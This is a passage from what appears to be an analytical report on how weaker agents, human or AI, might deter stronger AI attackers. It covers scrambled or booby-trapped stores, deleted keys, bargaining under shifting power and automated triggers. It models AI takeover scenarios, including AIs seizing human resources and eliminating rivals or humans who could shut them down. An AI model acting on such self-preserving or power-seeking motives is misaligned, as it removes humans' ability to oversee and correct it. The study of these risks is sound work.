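A shortcut for breaking the cipher would be more serious, and nobody has proved that ciphers of this kind have none. *Creating a Cooperative Future* (Omohundro, 2009) relies on a similar assumption, the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. If the conjecture is true, a weaker agent can, with little effort, set problems that use up a stronger one's resources. Omohundro thinks this may allow some weaker agents to coexist with stronger ones. But P ≠ NP would only guarantee that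 some cases of a problem are hard, and a cipher needs finding the key to be hard almost every time. An Attacker that is better at mathematics might also know of a weakness that the Defender has missed.

The Defender can rule out shortcuts with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message. Arthur B. proposed this for energy, modeled on two strands of DNA that bind to each other. *Quantum Enhanced Energy Distribution for Information Heat Engines* (2016) describes a close physical parallel. In a pair of perfectly matched random bits, neither bit is useful as fuel by itself, but together they can yield kT ln 2 of work. An entangled pair of quantum bits can yield twice as much. The Defender could keep one half of each pair in the hall and the other half elsewhere. No amount of computing would let a thief use the half it captured, but the "key" would be as large as the store.

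The Defender must also never use the same arrangement twice. If it scrambled a thousand identical blocks the same way, the thief could ruin one block by measuring it and then know the arrangement of the other 999. Zhao and colleagues describe the same method for erasing copies of an ordinary bit string, where one reads the first copy and uses it to clear the rest. *From the Unknown to the Desired* (2026) finds that, as the number of identical copies of a quantum state grows without limit, not knowing the state no longer reduces the work one can extract.

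That result sets no limit on computing time. Zhao and colleagues show that some quantum states stay protected from thieves limited to efficient methods, even with many copies. With N copies of a state of n quantum bits, an efficient method can extract at most about log₂(N)/n of the available work. For a million copies of a 1,000-bit state, this is about 2%. They suggest that such results may have cryptographic uses in storing and transferring energy.

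### Merkle's objection

One commenter on Linksvayer's post had asked Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer who also works on nanotechnology, about energy encryption. Merkle reportedly agreed that one could store some energy so that only the key would release it. But the thief could still get a great deal of other energy, for example by collecting all the hydrogen atoms and fusing them.

Scrambling 10^23 two-state cells at room temperature can protect 290 joules, enough to lift a 30-kilogram weight by one metre. If each cell is made from a single hydrogen atom, the atoms together weigh about a sixth of a gram. Fusing them into helium would release about 10^11 joules, several hundred million times as much as scrambling protects, and burning them in air would release about 24,000 joules (own calculation). The thief needs no key for either, because hydrogen fuses and burns equally well in any arrangement.

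The objection applies to batteries too. Hiding the state of a two-state cell adds at most one bit to the thief's uncertainty. If the thief can exchange heat with the surroundings, this reduces the work it can extract by at most kT ln 2 per cell, no matter how much energy the cell contains. An electron from a lithium-ion battery delivers about 200 times that amount. Even if every electron had its own cell and only the owner knew which half of the cells were charged, the secret would protect only about 1% of the energy. The thief could connect all the cells to a motor and let the charged ones run down. Arora and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the battery cannot exchange heat with anything, but a thief would have no reason to keep it isolated.

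Scrambling protects data much better than it protects hardware. The value of a set of model weights lies entirely in the arrangement of its bits, so encrypted weights are worthless to a thief without the key, although the thief can still wipe the disks and reuse them. Processors are harder to protect because they work for anyone who supplies power.

Suppose that of the 100 units in the Defender's hall, the processors account for 60, the batteries for 15 and the data for 25. Encrypting all the data then makes only 25% of the hall unusable. Like Shulman's traps, this lets the Defender bargain for part of its resources, but it falls far short of the 94% needed for full deterrence.

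Omohundro's slides describe future machines in which every atom has an exact place. Owning matter or energy would then mean knowing where it is and having the equipment to influence it. Even a projectile would benefit a target that detected it in time and could capture its energy and material. More of a machine's value would lie in its arrangement, so scrambling would protect more of that value. Nobody without the plan could use a processor that had been taken apart atom by atom, though Merkle's objection would still apply to the atoms themselves.

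### Why the threat is easier to believe

Where scrambling works, it has an important advantage over destruction because the Defender loses very little by doing it. This example assumes that the Defender can scramble 95% of the hall, loses only 0.1 units by doing so, and keeps the key secret. These assumptions are too generous for a hall full of processors if Merkle's objection is right, but they make the two threats easy to compare.

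| Defender's response to an attack | Attacker expects | Defender expects |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 85 | 10 |
| Destroys 95% | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scrambles 95% | −0.5 | 9.9 |

The Attacker does equally badly in the last two rows. The Defender does much better by scrambling because, in the one case in ten where the attack fails, it can unscramble everything and carry on. Compared with doing nothing, destroying the hall leaves it 9.5 units worse off, while scrambling leaves it only 0.1 worse off. Under strict backward induction the Defender would still do nothing, but even a slight dislike of being robbed would change its choice.

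The Defender can remove even this small temptation by keeping the store scrambled all the time and unlocking only what it currently needs. It then has no decision to make when an attack begins. If it mistakes something harmless for an attack, it can unscramble the store, which a Defender that has burnt its batteries cannot do.

This also partly answers Linksvayer's doubt that a remnant of the agent could recover the energy after the danger had passed. The remnant would only need to carry a key of a few hundred bits and have a way to get back to the store.

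However, an agent that protects itself by scrambling has to give up some efficiency, even if nobody ever attacks. Omohundro's slides describe an agent with no enemies as building itself compactly, with little redundancy and with data that is easy to read. The slides add that such a system would be very vulnerable in a conflict.

### Extortion and the deleted key

Scrambling a battery gives the thief a reason to go after the key, because getting it makes the battery valuable again. A burnt battery stays useless to the thief whatever the Defender does next.

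The Defender needs the key whenever it draws on the store, so an intruder that controls the Defender's machines may be able to find the key in working memory and copy it. The key is only a few hundred bits long, and an intruder with a copy can unscramble the store even if the Defender then deletes the original.

If the thief cannot copy the key, it can try to extort it by threatening something else the Defender values. It can also hold the store for ransom. Once the thief has captured the hall, its store and the Defender's key are useless without each other, so both sides would gain from a deal.

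Scrambling can fail to deter an Attacker that expects such a deal. Suppose that 95 of the hall's 100 units are scrambled and that the Attacker expects to get half of them in return for letting the Defender have the rest. A successful attack then brings it 5 + 47.5 = 52.5 units, and its expected gain is 0.9 × 52.5 − 5, or about 42. The attack pays if the Attacker expects to get more than about 0.6% of the scrambled units by bargaining. Scrambling therefore deters this Attacker only if the Attacker is almost certain that the Defender will never hand over the key.

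Omohundro's proposal deals with this by having the defeated system delete the key, which turns scrambling into destruction. By Landauer's principle, erasing a 256-bit key at room temperature takes as little as 7 × 10^−19 joules, regardless of the size of the store. The Defender can also wait until it has lost the hall before deleting the key. Unlike a Defender that destroys everything at the start, it can still use its resources if the attack fails.

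But waiting brings back the problem of the two-move game. After the conquest, the Defender can sell the key for perhaps 47.5 units or delete it and get nothing. If it cares only about resources, it sells, and the Attacker can foresee this. To make the threat credible, the Defender would again need a commitment, such as a device that deletes the key automatically when an intruder enters.

An agent that wants to preserve itself keeps spare copies of important data, and few things are more important to this Defender than the key. Even if the Defender has deleted every copy, it cannot easily prove this, and a thief that suspects a hidden backup may keep pressuring it for a key it no longer has.

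The Defender could instead split the key with a distant partner, so that neither part works alone. Capturing the Defender would then not give an attacker the whole key. But the Defender would need the partner's help whenever it wanted to use its own energy, and the partner could demand payment.

Mohr's booby-trapped store lies between scrambling and destruction. Its owner needs a key to use it, as with a scrambled store, but anyone who tries to open it without the key destroys the energy. The key can be much shorter than a cipher's because the thief cannot test millions of guesses. A thief with a single attempt has about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a 20-bit key. The trap also works for energy that scrambling cannot hide, such as the charge in an ordinary battery.

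A thief that can disable the detonator on a store rigged to explode gets everything without learning the key, whereas a scrambled store has no detonator to disable. Mohr also imagined a version in which the energy escapes in an apparently random pattern, so that only someone who knew the pattern in advance could keep turning a collector in the right direction to catch it. The explosion itself then does the scrambling, but the owner has to be ready to catch the energy as it escapes.

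## The case that such threats protect little

In Shulman's bargain, the Defender can keep at most dR + c, where dR is the resources it can ruin and c is what the Attacker would lose by fighting. This protects the Defender only if it can ruin a large share of the resources, the Attacker cares about the loss, and the limit does not shrink after the deal. There are reasons to doubt all three conditions.

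### Ruining enough to matter

Humans facing a hostile AI may be able to ruin very little of what it wants. The fighting itself might use few of the AI's resources, because destroying food supplies takes far less than keeping eight billion people fed and housed. Humans would therefore have to rely on dR.

Humans appear to need more land to live on than they could threaten to destroy. At Bangladesh's population density of about 1,300 people per square kilometre, eight billion people would occupy about 4% of the Earth's land, and farming currently uses about a third of it. If each of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads made 100 square kilometres useless to the AI, together they would ruin less than 1% of the land (own calculation).

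Land area is a crude measure, since an AI would value chip factories and power stations far more than fields, and there are fewer of them and they are easier to wreck. But an AI that could win the war could probably also rebuild them, so their loss might only delay it. Delay matters most to an AI that is just beginning to expand. Such an AI is more willing to make concessions to get the factories intact, but also more reluctant to leave any resources to humans.

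An agent that runs on computers is better placed to make such a threat, because breaking a computer is much easier than making land permanently unusable. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Guive Assadi of the AI company Mechanize discusses a future in which strong AIs consider killing weaker ones and running copies of themselves on the captured machines. He suggests that the weaker AIs might blow up their data center first, and "now there's nothing to steal".

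The host, Daniel Filan, objects that as computers become more valuable, people will invest more in making them hard to break. Assadi replies that spending on protection per computer has probably fallen since the days when each one filled a locked room. He adds that millions of AIs with jobs and bank accounts would have a strong motive to acquire the means to destroy themselves, which they could use in bargaining. Both regard the question as open. However, the trend Assadi cites comes mostly from cheap personal computers, and a hall of computers worth robbing is more like the early machines kept in locked rooms.

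### When the prize is not the point

A burnt-out hall still has a site, a connection to the power grid, and silicon and copper. If these make up more than about 6% of the hall's value to the Attacker, the Defender cannot destroy the 94% needed for full deterrence, even if it burns everything else. The value that remains grows as the Attacker gets better at building things from raw materials. The Defender also cannot destroy space or matter, two of the four resources on Omohundro's list.

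The Attacker may also want the Defender out of the way. Let e be the value to the Attacker of eliminating it. The condition for deterrence then becomes

p((1 − d)R + e) ≤ c.

With the original figures for the hall, a threat to destroy 95% works only if e is less than about 0.6 units, and even a threat to destroy everything works only if e is less than about 5.6 units (own example). A Defender that burns the processors it runs on may also eliminate itself, which would give the Attacker the benefit e even if the attack fails.

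Getting rid of a dangerous rival can easily be worth more than that. On AXRP, Filan suggests that early AIs would want to kill humans mainly because humans might stop them or build competing AIs. Suppose an agent values each period's income at 99% of the previous period's, and faces a 1% risk in every period that someone will shut it down. This risk halves the value of its future, from 100 periods' income to about 50 (own calculation), so the agent would give up a great deal to get rid of whoever could shut it down. Unlike a threat to strike back, a threat to burn one's own batteries does not create such a motive, but it does nothing to remove one that already exists.

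Some attackers would want the destruction that the Defender threatens. Omohundro (2013), in *Some simple systems would be very harmful*, sorts harmful systems into seven categories. "Greedy" systems value control over as much matter and free energy as possible, so they lose something when a Defender burns its store. "Destructive" systems value using up free energy as fast as possible, so burning the store gives them what they want. "Murderous" systems value the destruction of other systems, so they would count the wrecked hall as a success. Omohundro thinks the worst categories would be especially hard to contain because they have no positive goals to bargain over, and that anyone with the design of a powerful autonomous system could produce them with simple changes to its utility function.

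Omohundro credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with a possible way to bargain even with a destructive system. If the system's survival is uncertain, another agent could offer it a better chance of achieving some destruction in return for a protected zone. The two would build a new agent to replace them both, and it would value destruction outside the zone and the bargainer's goals inside it. Omohundro warns that the transition would be very dangerous for both sides and full of opportunities for deception. The bargainer must also be able to improve the destructive system's chances, and a weak Defender may be unable to do that.

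An AI could also harm the Defender without wanting anything it owns, for example by polluting its surroundings. Thompson suggests that the victims could pay such an AI to stop, and would have more reason to do so the greater the harm. But if they own nothing the AI wants, they can neither pay it nor deter it by threatening to destroy what they own. Finally, an Attacker that does want the prize might refuse on principle to yield to threats.

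### Deals with a growing Attacker

A deal that satisfies the Attacker today may not satisfy it next year. Goldstein expects AI systems to keep gaining power over humans for three reasons: more data and computing power improve them predictably, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI increasingly helps build better AI. A stronger Attacker loses less in a fight, so c falls.

If c falls from 5 units to 1, the limit in Shulman's bargain only drops from 30 units to 26. The limit drops much further if the Attacker also learns to disarm the traps, to 13.5 units if it can disarm half of them and to 1 unit if it can disarm them all.

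The Attacker could promise not to exploit its new strength, but nothing would force it to keep the promise. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer some deal to a fight but at least one cannot trust the other to keep it. The side that is falling behind may then prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

A two-year example shows how this happens (own example). A power plant will deliver 50 units of energy this year and 50 next year. The winner of a fight gets all the energy still to come, minus 20% that the fighting destroys. The Defender's chance of winning a fight is 85% this year but only 10% next year.

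1. By fighting now, the Defender can expect 0.85 × 0.8 × 100 = 68 units, and the Attacker 12.
2. If they keep the peace, the Defender can receive at most all 50 of this year's units.
3. Next year the Attacker could expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 50 = 36 units from fighting, so it will leave the Defender at most 14.
4. Peace is therefore worth at most 64 units to the Defender, and it fights now.

Both would have been better off with 75 units for the Defender and 25 for the Attacker. But the Attacker would have had to settle for 25 units next year when it could fight for 36, and the Defender knows this. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell proves that, in general, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, the amount the sides save by not fighting. Here, the Attacker's value from fighting rises by 24 units, from 12 to 36,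 while peace saves only 20.

Traps help with this problem because they increase the surplus. If they raised the destruction from 20% to 40% in both years, fighting now would give the Defender 51 units, while peace could give it up to 73. The threat can therefore stabilise a deal with a growing Attacker, as long as the Attacker does not outgrow the traps.

Powell also admits that the condition seems to require a very large shift in power, and that a side losing ground can often make up part of the loss by spending more on arms. Goldstein's three reasons suggest that shifts between humans and AI could be unusually large. Sudden shifts would be the most dangerous, because rational opponents may be able to adjust their deals to gradual ones.

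Handing over resources can shift power too. Powell's earlier article shows that the same mechanism can cause war over things that make their owner stronger, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Computing power is one of these things, because each processor the Defender hands over could help the Attacker find a way around the remaining traps.

The rising side could avoid the problem by limiting its own future strength, as states do when they create demilitarised zones or abandon arms programmes. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) models two sides with complete information and finds that shifts in power never lead to war if the sides can negotiate over what determines their power. The Attacker might, for example, agree not to develop tools for disarming the Defender's traps. But the Defender would need a way to check that the Attacker had complied, and Goldstein sees no obvious compromise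 over an AI's right to improve itself, since even limited improvement shifts power a little.

### How long a weaker Defender can hold out

A growing Attacker sometimes needs a lot of resources to conquer others. Omohundro distinguishes three situations. A system with too little matter or free energy cannot defend itself at all. An attacker whose resources are a large enough multiple of the defender's can overcome it by sending a strong enough force against each small part. Between these two cases, a defender can survive for long periods against a stronger attacker. Each side would spread out, act quickly and try to make the other use up resources on observing and predicting it. Omohundro does not estimate the multiple needed to overcome a defender, but thinks it is important to find out, because anyone hoping to stop a harmful system would need at least that large an advantage in resources.

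In the middle range c is large, so the Defender may need no threat. Carrying out a threat could push the Defender out of that range. Suppose an attacker needs ten times its opponent's resources to be sure of winning (own example). A Defender with 20 units can hold out against an Attacker with 100. If the Defender destroys 15 of its units, the Attacker has twenty times its resources and is sure to win. Destroying resources makes more sense for a Defender that would lose anyway.

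Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, argues that at very large distances, conquest would cost an attacker more than it could gain. The essay imagines two equally advanced civilisations 2.5 million light years apart, each using the energy of a whole galaxy. The attacker has three main weapons:

- Lasers could vaporise a planet without warning, but the attacker would have to aim them using information that is five million years out of date when they arrive. They would hit planets and stars, which move predictably, and miss habitats that change course at random.
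- Projectiles travelling close to the speed of light could steer towards moving targets. But the defender might have up to 250,000 years to notice them, and would only need to nudge them off course.
- Invasion ships would have to slow down on arrival, which would make them visible for thousands of years.

An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would therefore end up with fewer of them if it invaded a well-defended galaxy. This is some evidence that c need not shrink as technology advances. But a weak Defender can take little reassurance from it, because Millidge assumes the two sides' resources are within a factor of ten of each other. Millidge also expects defenders to have a much smaller advantage in conflicts between neighbouring solar systems, and makes exceptions for ideologically motivated attackers and unprepared young civilisations.

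In his summary of the argument, Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours points out that present-day humanity, on a single planet with a predictable orbit, is the kind of target that the lasers would hit. A data centre at a fixed location has the same weakness. The Defender could scatter its machines, but Millidge notes that widely separated computers take longer to communicate, so minds running on them think more slowly.

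The essay largely leaves out computer intrusion, the Attacker's best tool in the case of the hall. Millidge expects defence to win against intrusion as well in the long run, because cryptography favours the defender when the two sides are evenly matched, but the Defender and Attacker in the hall are not.

### Security without threats

A weak agent might do better to rely on restraints that strong agents have their own reasons to accept. In Thompson's models, even an AI that humans cannot punish may take only part of what they produce, either because they could move to a rival AI's territory or because robbing them of everything would leave them with no reason to keep producing. Suppose that taking everything brings the AI S units now and s units in every later period, while taking a moderate amount brings it T units in every period. If it values the next period's units at a fraction δ of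 this period's, it chooses moderation when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With S = 100, s = 20 and T = 60, the AI is moderate if δ is at least 0.5 (this report's own example). Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot impose credible sanctions, humans have nowhere to go, and the AI is short-sighted. However, like producing only enough to live on, this protects future work but not existing processors.

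In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that seizing property even from owners who no longer do useful work would make everyone else fear being next, and stop working and investing. Assadi considers this the main reason the other 49 US states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which is about $1 trillion excluding federal property. They could change the constitution to allow it and would easily win a civil war. Assadi also cites the economic collapse after the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and seized crops between 1918 and 1921, though a civil war was also going on at the time.

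Assadi therefore proposes giving AIs property rights under the same law as humans. If the strongest AIs then robbed humans because humans were useless, somewhat weaker AIs would expect the same treatment once newer models had made them obsolete. The weaker AIs might refuse to work for the strongest ones or demand higher wages. Peter Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also propose that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue, but they expect peace to come from repeated trade between humans and AIs, whereas Assadi's argument does not depend on AIs wanting anything from humans.

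In the condition for deterrence, lost trust, like lost trade, adds to the Attacker's losses from an attack. Robbing the hall brings the Attacker 85 units if nobody else reacts. Suppose the Attacker also earns 1,000 units from dealing with other agents, and the robbery would frighten away a tenth of this business. It would lose 100 units to gain 85, so it would leave the hall alone even if the Defender had no traps (own example).

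This works only if the other agents see the robbery as a danger to themselves. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs would not see the robbery of humans that way. Someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen does not conclude that the farmer is a thief. AIs could likewise respect one another's property and still take that of humans, who could not put up much of a fight.

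Yudkowsky and Soares add that AIs may not have to judge one another by past behaviour, because they might be able to inspect each other's minds or jointly build another AI that they trust to represent them. Humans could not safely take part, because they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a legal system that left most property to humans with a city whose laws gave most of the property and all the big decisions to mice. The humans in such a city would eventually take over, though nobody could predict when.

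Assadi doubts that AIs will coordinate so well, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and one party could hide a back door in a jointly built AI. Assadi also thinks the main reason people do not trade with animals is that animals cannot understand an offer, whereas humans can. Someone selling ice cream on a beach may not understand Amazon's contracts, but Amazon does not seize the ice cream. On AXRP, Filan is not fully persuaded, because pigs have some grasp of not wanting to die and people eat them anyway.

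Assadi accepts that the argument fails if a single AI quickly outstrips everyone else, or if AIs can coordinate almost perfectly. The British colonisation of Tasmania is a historical warning, because a much stronger society suddenly met one with which it shared no legal system and nearly wiped it out. Assadi considers this less likely if many kinds of AI join the economy gradually, while they still need human partners and courts. A weak AI would likewise be safer if it owned its hall under rules the Attacker already depended on.

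## Would the defender carry out the threat?

The condition for full deterrence and Shulman's bargain both assume that the Attacker believes the threat. In the two-move game the Attacker has no reason to believe it, because the Defender loses by destroying the hall once an attack is under way. Supporters and sceptics of such threats disagree first about whether the Defender can make them believable.

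### When destruction is worthwhile

The two-move game assumed that the Defender cares only about its own resources. But a thief might use stolen processors to attack the Defender's allies, or to pursue goals that the Defender opposes. Suppose that each unit the Attacker captures harms the Defender by h units (own derivation). If the Defender does nothing, it expects

(1 − p)R − hpR.

If it destroys a share d of the hall, the part it may keep and the part the Attacker may capture shrink in the same proportion, so it expects

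(1 − d)[(1 − p)R − hpR].

Destroying is better only if the expression in square brackets is negative, which means that

h > (1 − p)/p.

With p = 0.9, h must be greater than about 0.11. Suppose capturing the hall would make the Attacker 12 percentage points more likely to take a second hall of the same size from the Defender. Then h would be 0.12, and the Defender would have reason to burn the first hall.

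The share d drops out of the condition, so in a single encounter a threat to destroy a quarter of the resources is as believable as a threat to destroy all of them. The threat is most believable when the Defender is almost certain to lose. If each side has an even chance of winning, h must be greater than 1, which means the Defender must mind the Attacker's gain more than its own loss. If the Attacker wins 99 times in 100, an h of just over 0.01 is enough.

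A Defender could also wait until it has clearly lost. By then p is effectively 1, so any harm makes destruction worthwhile. But the Defender would then have to destroy machines that the Attacker already controls.

If loss is certain and h is zero, the Defender gets nothing whether or not it burns the hall. It is therefore indifferent, so backward induction does not determine what it will do. It might burn the hall out of spite. But even if the traps would destroy everything, an Attacker that uses up 5 units in attacking would stay away only if it thought the Defender was at least 95% likely to use them.

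### The late offer

The Attacker can also remove this uncertainty by offering the Defender a small share. Suppose the Attacker is certain to win and offers one unit in return for leaving the traps alone. The Defender must choose between one unit and nothing, so it accepts. The Attacker captures 99 units and has used 5, for a net gain of 94. Under Shulman's bargain, a Defender with traps on 95% of the hall could get up to 100 units, but it may get only one if it can still change its mind.

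A Defender that suffers from the thief's success will hold out for more, but not necessarily for much more. If the traps would destroy 95 of the 100 units, it accepts an offer of x units when

x − h(100 − x) ≥ −5h,

or x ≥ 95h/(1 + h). With h = 0.05, the Attacker has to offer about 4.5 units and still gains about 90. Even with h = 0.5, an offer of 32 units is enough (own calculation).

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes the stage of a conflict in which such offers arise. Once a threat has failed to deter, the threatener's only reason to carry it out is the commitment to do so. Both sides would then like to undo the commitment, but they may fail because they disagree about how.

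The Attacker's offer has to be believable too, because the Attacker could take the unit back once the Defender had disarmed the traps. It could let the Defender carry away a charged battery first. An indifferent Defender would then have no reason to break the deal, but one with a positive h might take the battery and burn the rest. In that case they could exchange a little at a time, as in Shulman's gradual deal and as Schelling recommends when the parties do not trust each other.

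An Attacker that expects its late offer to succeed will attack. The Defender must therefore be committed to carrying out the threat even when it would rather accept an offer.

### Giving up the choice

Schelling's essay is the original account of how to make such a threat believable. Some threats are only statements of what one would do anyway, such as fighting back when attacked. Others need a commitment because one would otherwise choose not to carry them out. Schelling describes this as a paradox: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

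Schelling gives an example close to the case of the hall. A person who visibly carries explosives and keeps control of them may deter an assault much less well than one whose explosives are bound to go off in any assault. In the second case, the assailant has the last chance to avoid the explosion, and is less likely to attack the more certain it is.

The destruction must still depend on what the Attacker does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) shows that a possible catastrophe deters neither player if it would hit both whatever either one chooses, because it cancels out when they compare their options.

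*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States could reassure its rivals if AI gave it a decisive advantage. It distinguishes two ways to make a commitment credible. Costly signals convey information or change incentives, while "foreclosure guarantees" make an action difficult or impossible. An automatic trigger that the Defender cannot switch off is a foreclosure guarantee.

The Soviet Union partly automated its nuclear retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe how "Dead Hand", once activated, used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and had also lost contact with the country's leaders, it gave the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker, who made the final decision.

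Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether full automation makes a threat more convincing. Their survey participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO sends missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin keeps control of the weapons, and in the other a computer would launch them automatically.

- Among 800 members of the British public, automation raised the estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat by about 12 percentage points. The share who strongly opposed defying Putin rose from 10.9% to 20%.
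- A second survey of about 1,060 people left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.
- Among 117 British Members of Parliament, automation made no difference to credibility. They put the chance of a nuclear strike at about 39% in both versions. Even so, automation reduced their support for defying the threat by about nine points.

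Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in control, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to the public. The results give some support to automatic triggers, but they come from people judging a hypothetical nuclear crisis. The surveys also stated that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on, but a Defender would have to prove this itself.

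The Defender would also have to define precisely what sets off the trigger. Schelling warns that if the limit is vague, both sides will want to interpret it generously when the time comes. But if the limit is precise, the Attacker can stay just below it. For example, if the traps respond only to a full invasion, the Attacker can steal the use of a few processors every month.

Schelling's answer to gradual aggression is to divide the threat into small steps too. The Defender could do this by wiring its racks or batteries separately, so that it could burn them in stages. Burning the first few would show that the Defender was serious about the rest, and it would still have resources to protect.

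### Surviving the first blow

A trigger deters only if it still works after the attack has begun. Nuclear strategists faced the same problem in the 1950s. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) argued that to prevent a nuclear war, a country had to be able to strike second, that is, to retaliate despite the damage from the enemy's first attack. Many people at the time believed that having nuclear weapons was enough.

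One journalist wrote that ten old bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter an enemy with ten thousand nuclear missiles. Wohlstetter argued that even if the bombers were spread over ten places and had extremely strong shelters, the chances of one of them surviving would be about one in a million.

Wohlstetter lists six hurdles for a deterrent force. It must operate in peacetime at a reasonable cost and without accidents, survive the enemy's attack, and make and communicate the decision to retaliate. Its weapons must then reach enemy territory, get past the defences there and destroy their targets even if those are sheltered.

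The last three hurdles hardly matter to a Defender that wants to destroy its own hall, because the target is right there. But survival and communication may be harder for it than for a nuclear power, because its traps are inside the machines the Attacker is breaking into, while a country can keep its missiles far from the cities they protect. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* says that the system controlling the weapons must also be able to survive the attack it is supposed to deter.

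The Attacker can also choose when to strike, which Wohlstetter considers one of an aggressor's great advantages. It might wait until engineers have disconnected the traps for maintenance, or take over the alarm before touching anything else.

The Defender could install several triggers. If each has a 10% chance of surviving an intrusion and they fail independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten survives (own example). Ten copies of the same program would probably share the same flaw, so the triggers would need different designs.

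A trigger could also go off when it stops receiving a regular signal from the Defender. An intruder that cut the connection or shut down the Defender would then set off the traps, although an ordinary power cut could do the same. An intruder that learned to imitate the signal could still stop the traps from going off.

### Delegation

The Defender could instead give the detonator to an outsider. Schelling argues that a representative can make a threat more credible if its instructions are difficult to change or if it has incentives of its own. An insurance company, for example, can threaten to go to court over a small accident more convincingly than a driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

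A security company that guarded hundreds of halls would be in a similar position. If it accepted even one bribe to leave the traps alone, its other customers' traps would lose their value, so the Attacker would have to offer the company much more than it would offer a Defender with nothing left to lose. The company would also need a link to the hall that the Attacker could not cut, and the Defender would have to trust the company with the power to destroy everything.

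Contracts with outsiders are often weaker than they look. Schelling imagines a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000 for a house they value at $20,000. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party and will lose $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. The bet is meant to force the seller to accept that price, but the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel it. If the third party refuses, the seller can threaten to accept $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing.

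The same thing could happen if the Defender pledged some resources it held elsewhere and agreed to lose them if it failed to burn the hall under attack. In the two-move game, a pledge of slightly more than 9.5 units would be enough to make it burn the hall. If the Attacker can make a late offer, the pledge must be much larger. With the traps unused, the Attacker can expect to capture 90 units instead of 4.5, so it would be willing to pay up to 85.5 units for the Defender's restraint. To rule out a deal, the pledge would have to be worth about 95 units, as much as the traps would destroy (own calculation). The Defender would also have to lose the units for good, because if they went to someone who could be paid to give them back, all three parties could still make a deal.

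### Paying in advance or only for backing down

In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) compare a loss that the defender suffers only if it backs down with one that it takes in advance. In their model, a defender holds a prize that a challenger wants. Only the defender knows its resolve, meaning whether it values the prize enough to fight for it. The defender sends a signal, and the challenger then decides whether to attack. If the challenger attacks, the defender either fights or gives up the prize.

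The defender can signal its resolve by "burning money", which means using up resources immediately, whatever happens later, as in expensive military exercises. It can also create an "audience cost", a loss it suffers only if the challenger attacks and the defender backs down. A government does this when it stakes its reputation on a public threat.

In one of the numerical illustrations, the prize is worth 3 units to a resolved defender and 0.8 to an unresolved one. Either type loses 1.5 units by going to war, whatever the outcome, and has a 60% chance of winning. A resolved defender therefore expects to gain 0.3 units by fighting, while an unresolved one expects to lose about 1.

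A challenger that is sure the defender will fight has a 40% chance of staying away. An unresolved defender could therefore gain 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 units by pretending to be resolved, so a resolved defender has to destroy at least that much to prove that it is not pretending. An audience cost of about 0.53 units would also discourage imitation, and a resolved defender would never incur it, because it fights when attacked. An audience cost of more than about 1 unit would make even an unresolved defender fight.

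Sawada and colleagues then add a new kind of commitment, in which the defender binds itself to a rule for which signal to send in each case before it learns how much it will value the prize. An unresolved defender can no longer imitate a resolved one, so a signal is informative even if the defender loses very little by sending it. In the illustration, that loss falls to 0.1 units, the smallest amount available.

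If the defender is more likely to be resolved than not, the best rule makes only an unresolved defender burn money. This saves money because the more likely type burns none, but it makes burning money a sign of weakness, the reverse of its usual meaning. The defender is still free to fight or give up later. Sawada and colleagues suggest that states could use laws or automated algorithms to enforce the rule.

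Large audience costs give the defender a better result than burning money does, with or without a binding rule. But if the defender can create only small audience costs, it will sometimes bluff when it is unresolved, and challengers will sometimes attack a resolved defender because they suspect a bluff. In that case, burning money under a binding rule gives the defender a higher payoff than audience costs do and makes war less likely.

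The Defender would be "burning money" in this model's sense if it destroyed some unrelated possession in peacetime to show that it was serious. Unlike destroying the hall, this would leave the prize intact, and the challenger would want it as much as before.

The Defender would have to burn a large amount to send such a signal. If the Attacker believes the threat, even a Defender that would never carry it out keeps its 100 units; otherwise, that Defender expects 10. It would therefore burn up to 90 units to be believed, so a sincere Defender would have to burn at least 90 to distinguish itself (own calculation). A binding signalling rule would use far fewer resources, but it would also reveal when the Defender was not prepared to burn the hall.

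### Reputation

A Defender that expects many attacks has another reason to carry out its threat, which is to make its later threats believable. Schelling notes that someone threatened with local aggression can point to this benefit even when fighting back would not otherwise be worth it.

Suppose the Defender has several halls like the first one. Burning a hall under attack leaves the Defender 9.5 units worse off than doing nothing. But if this prevents a later attack on another hall, the Defender keeps 100 units there instead of an expected 10. Burning the first hall is worthwhile if it has more than about an 11% chance of preventing such an attack (own example).

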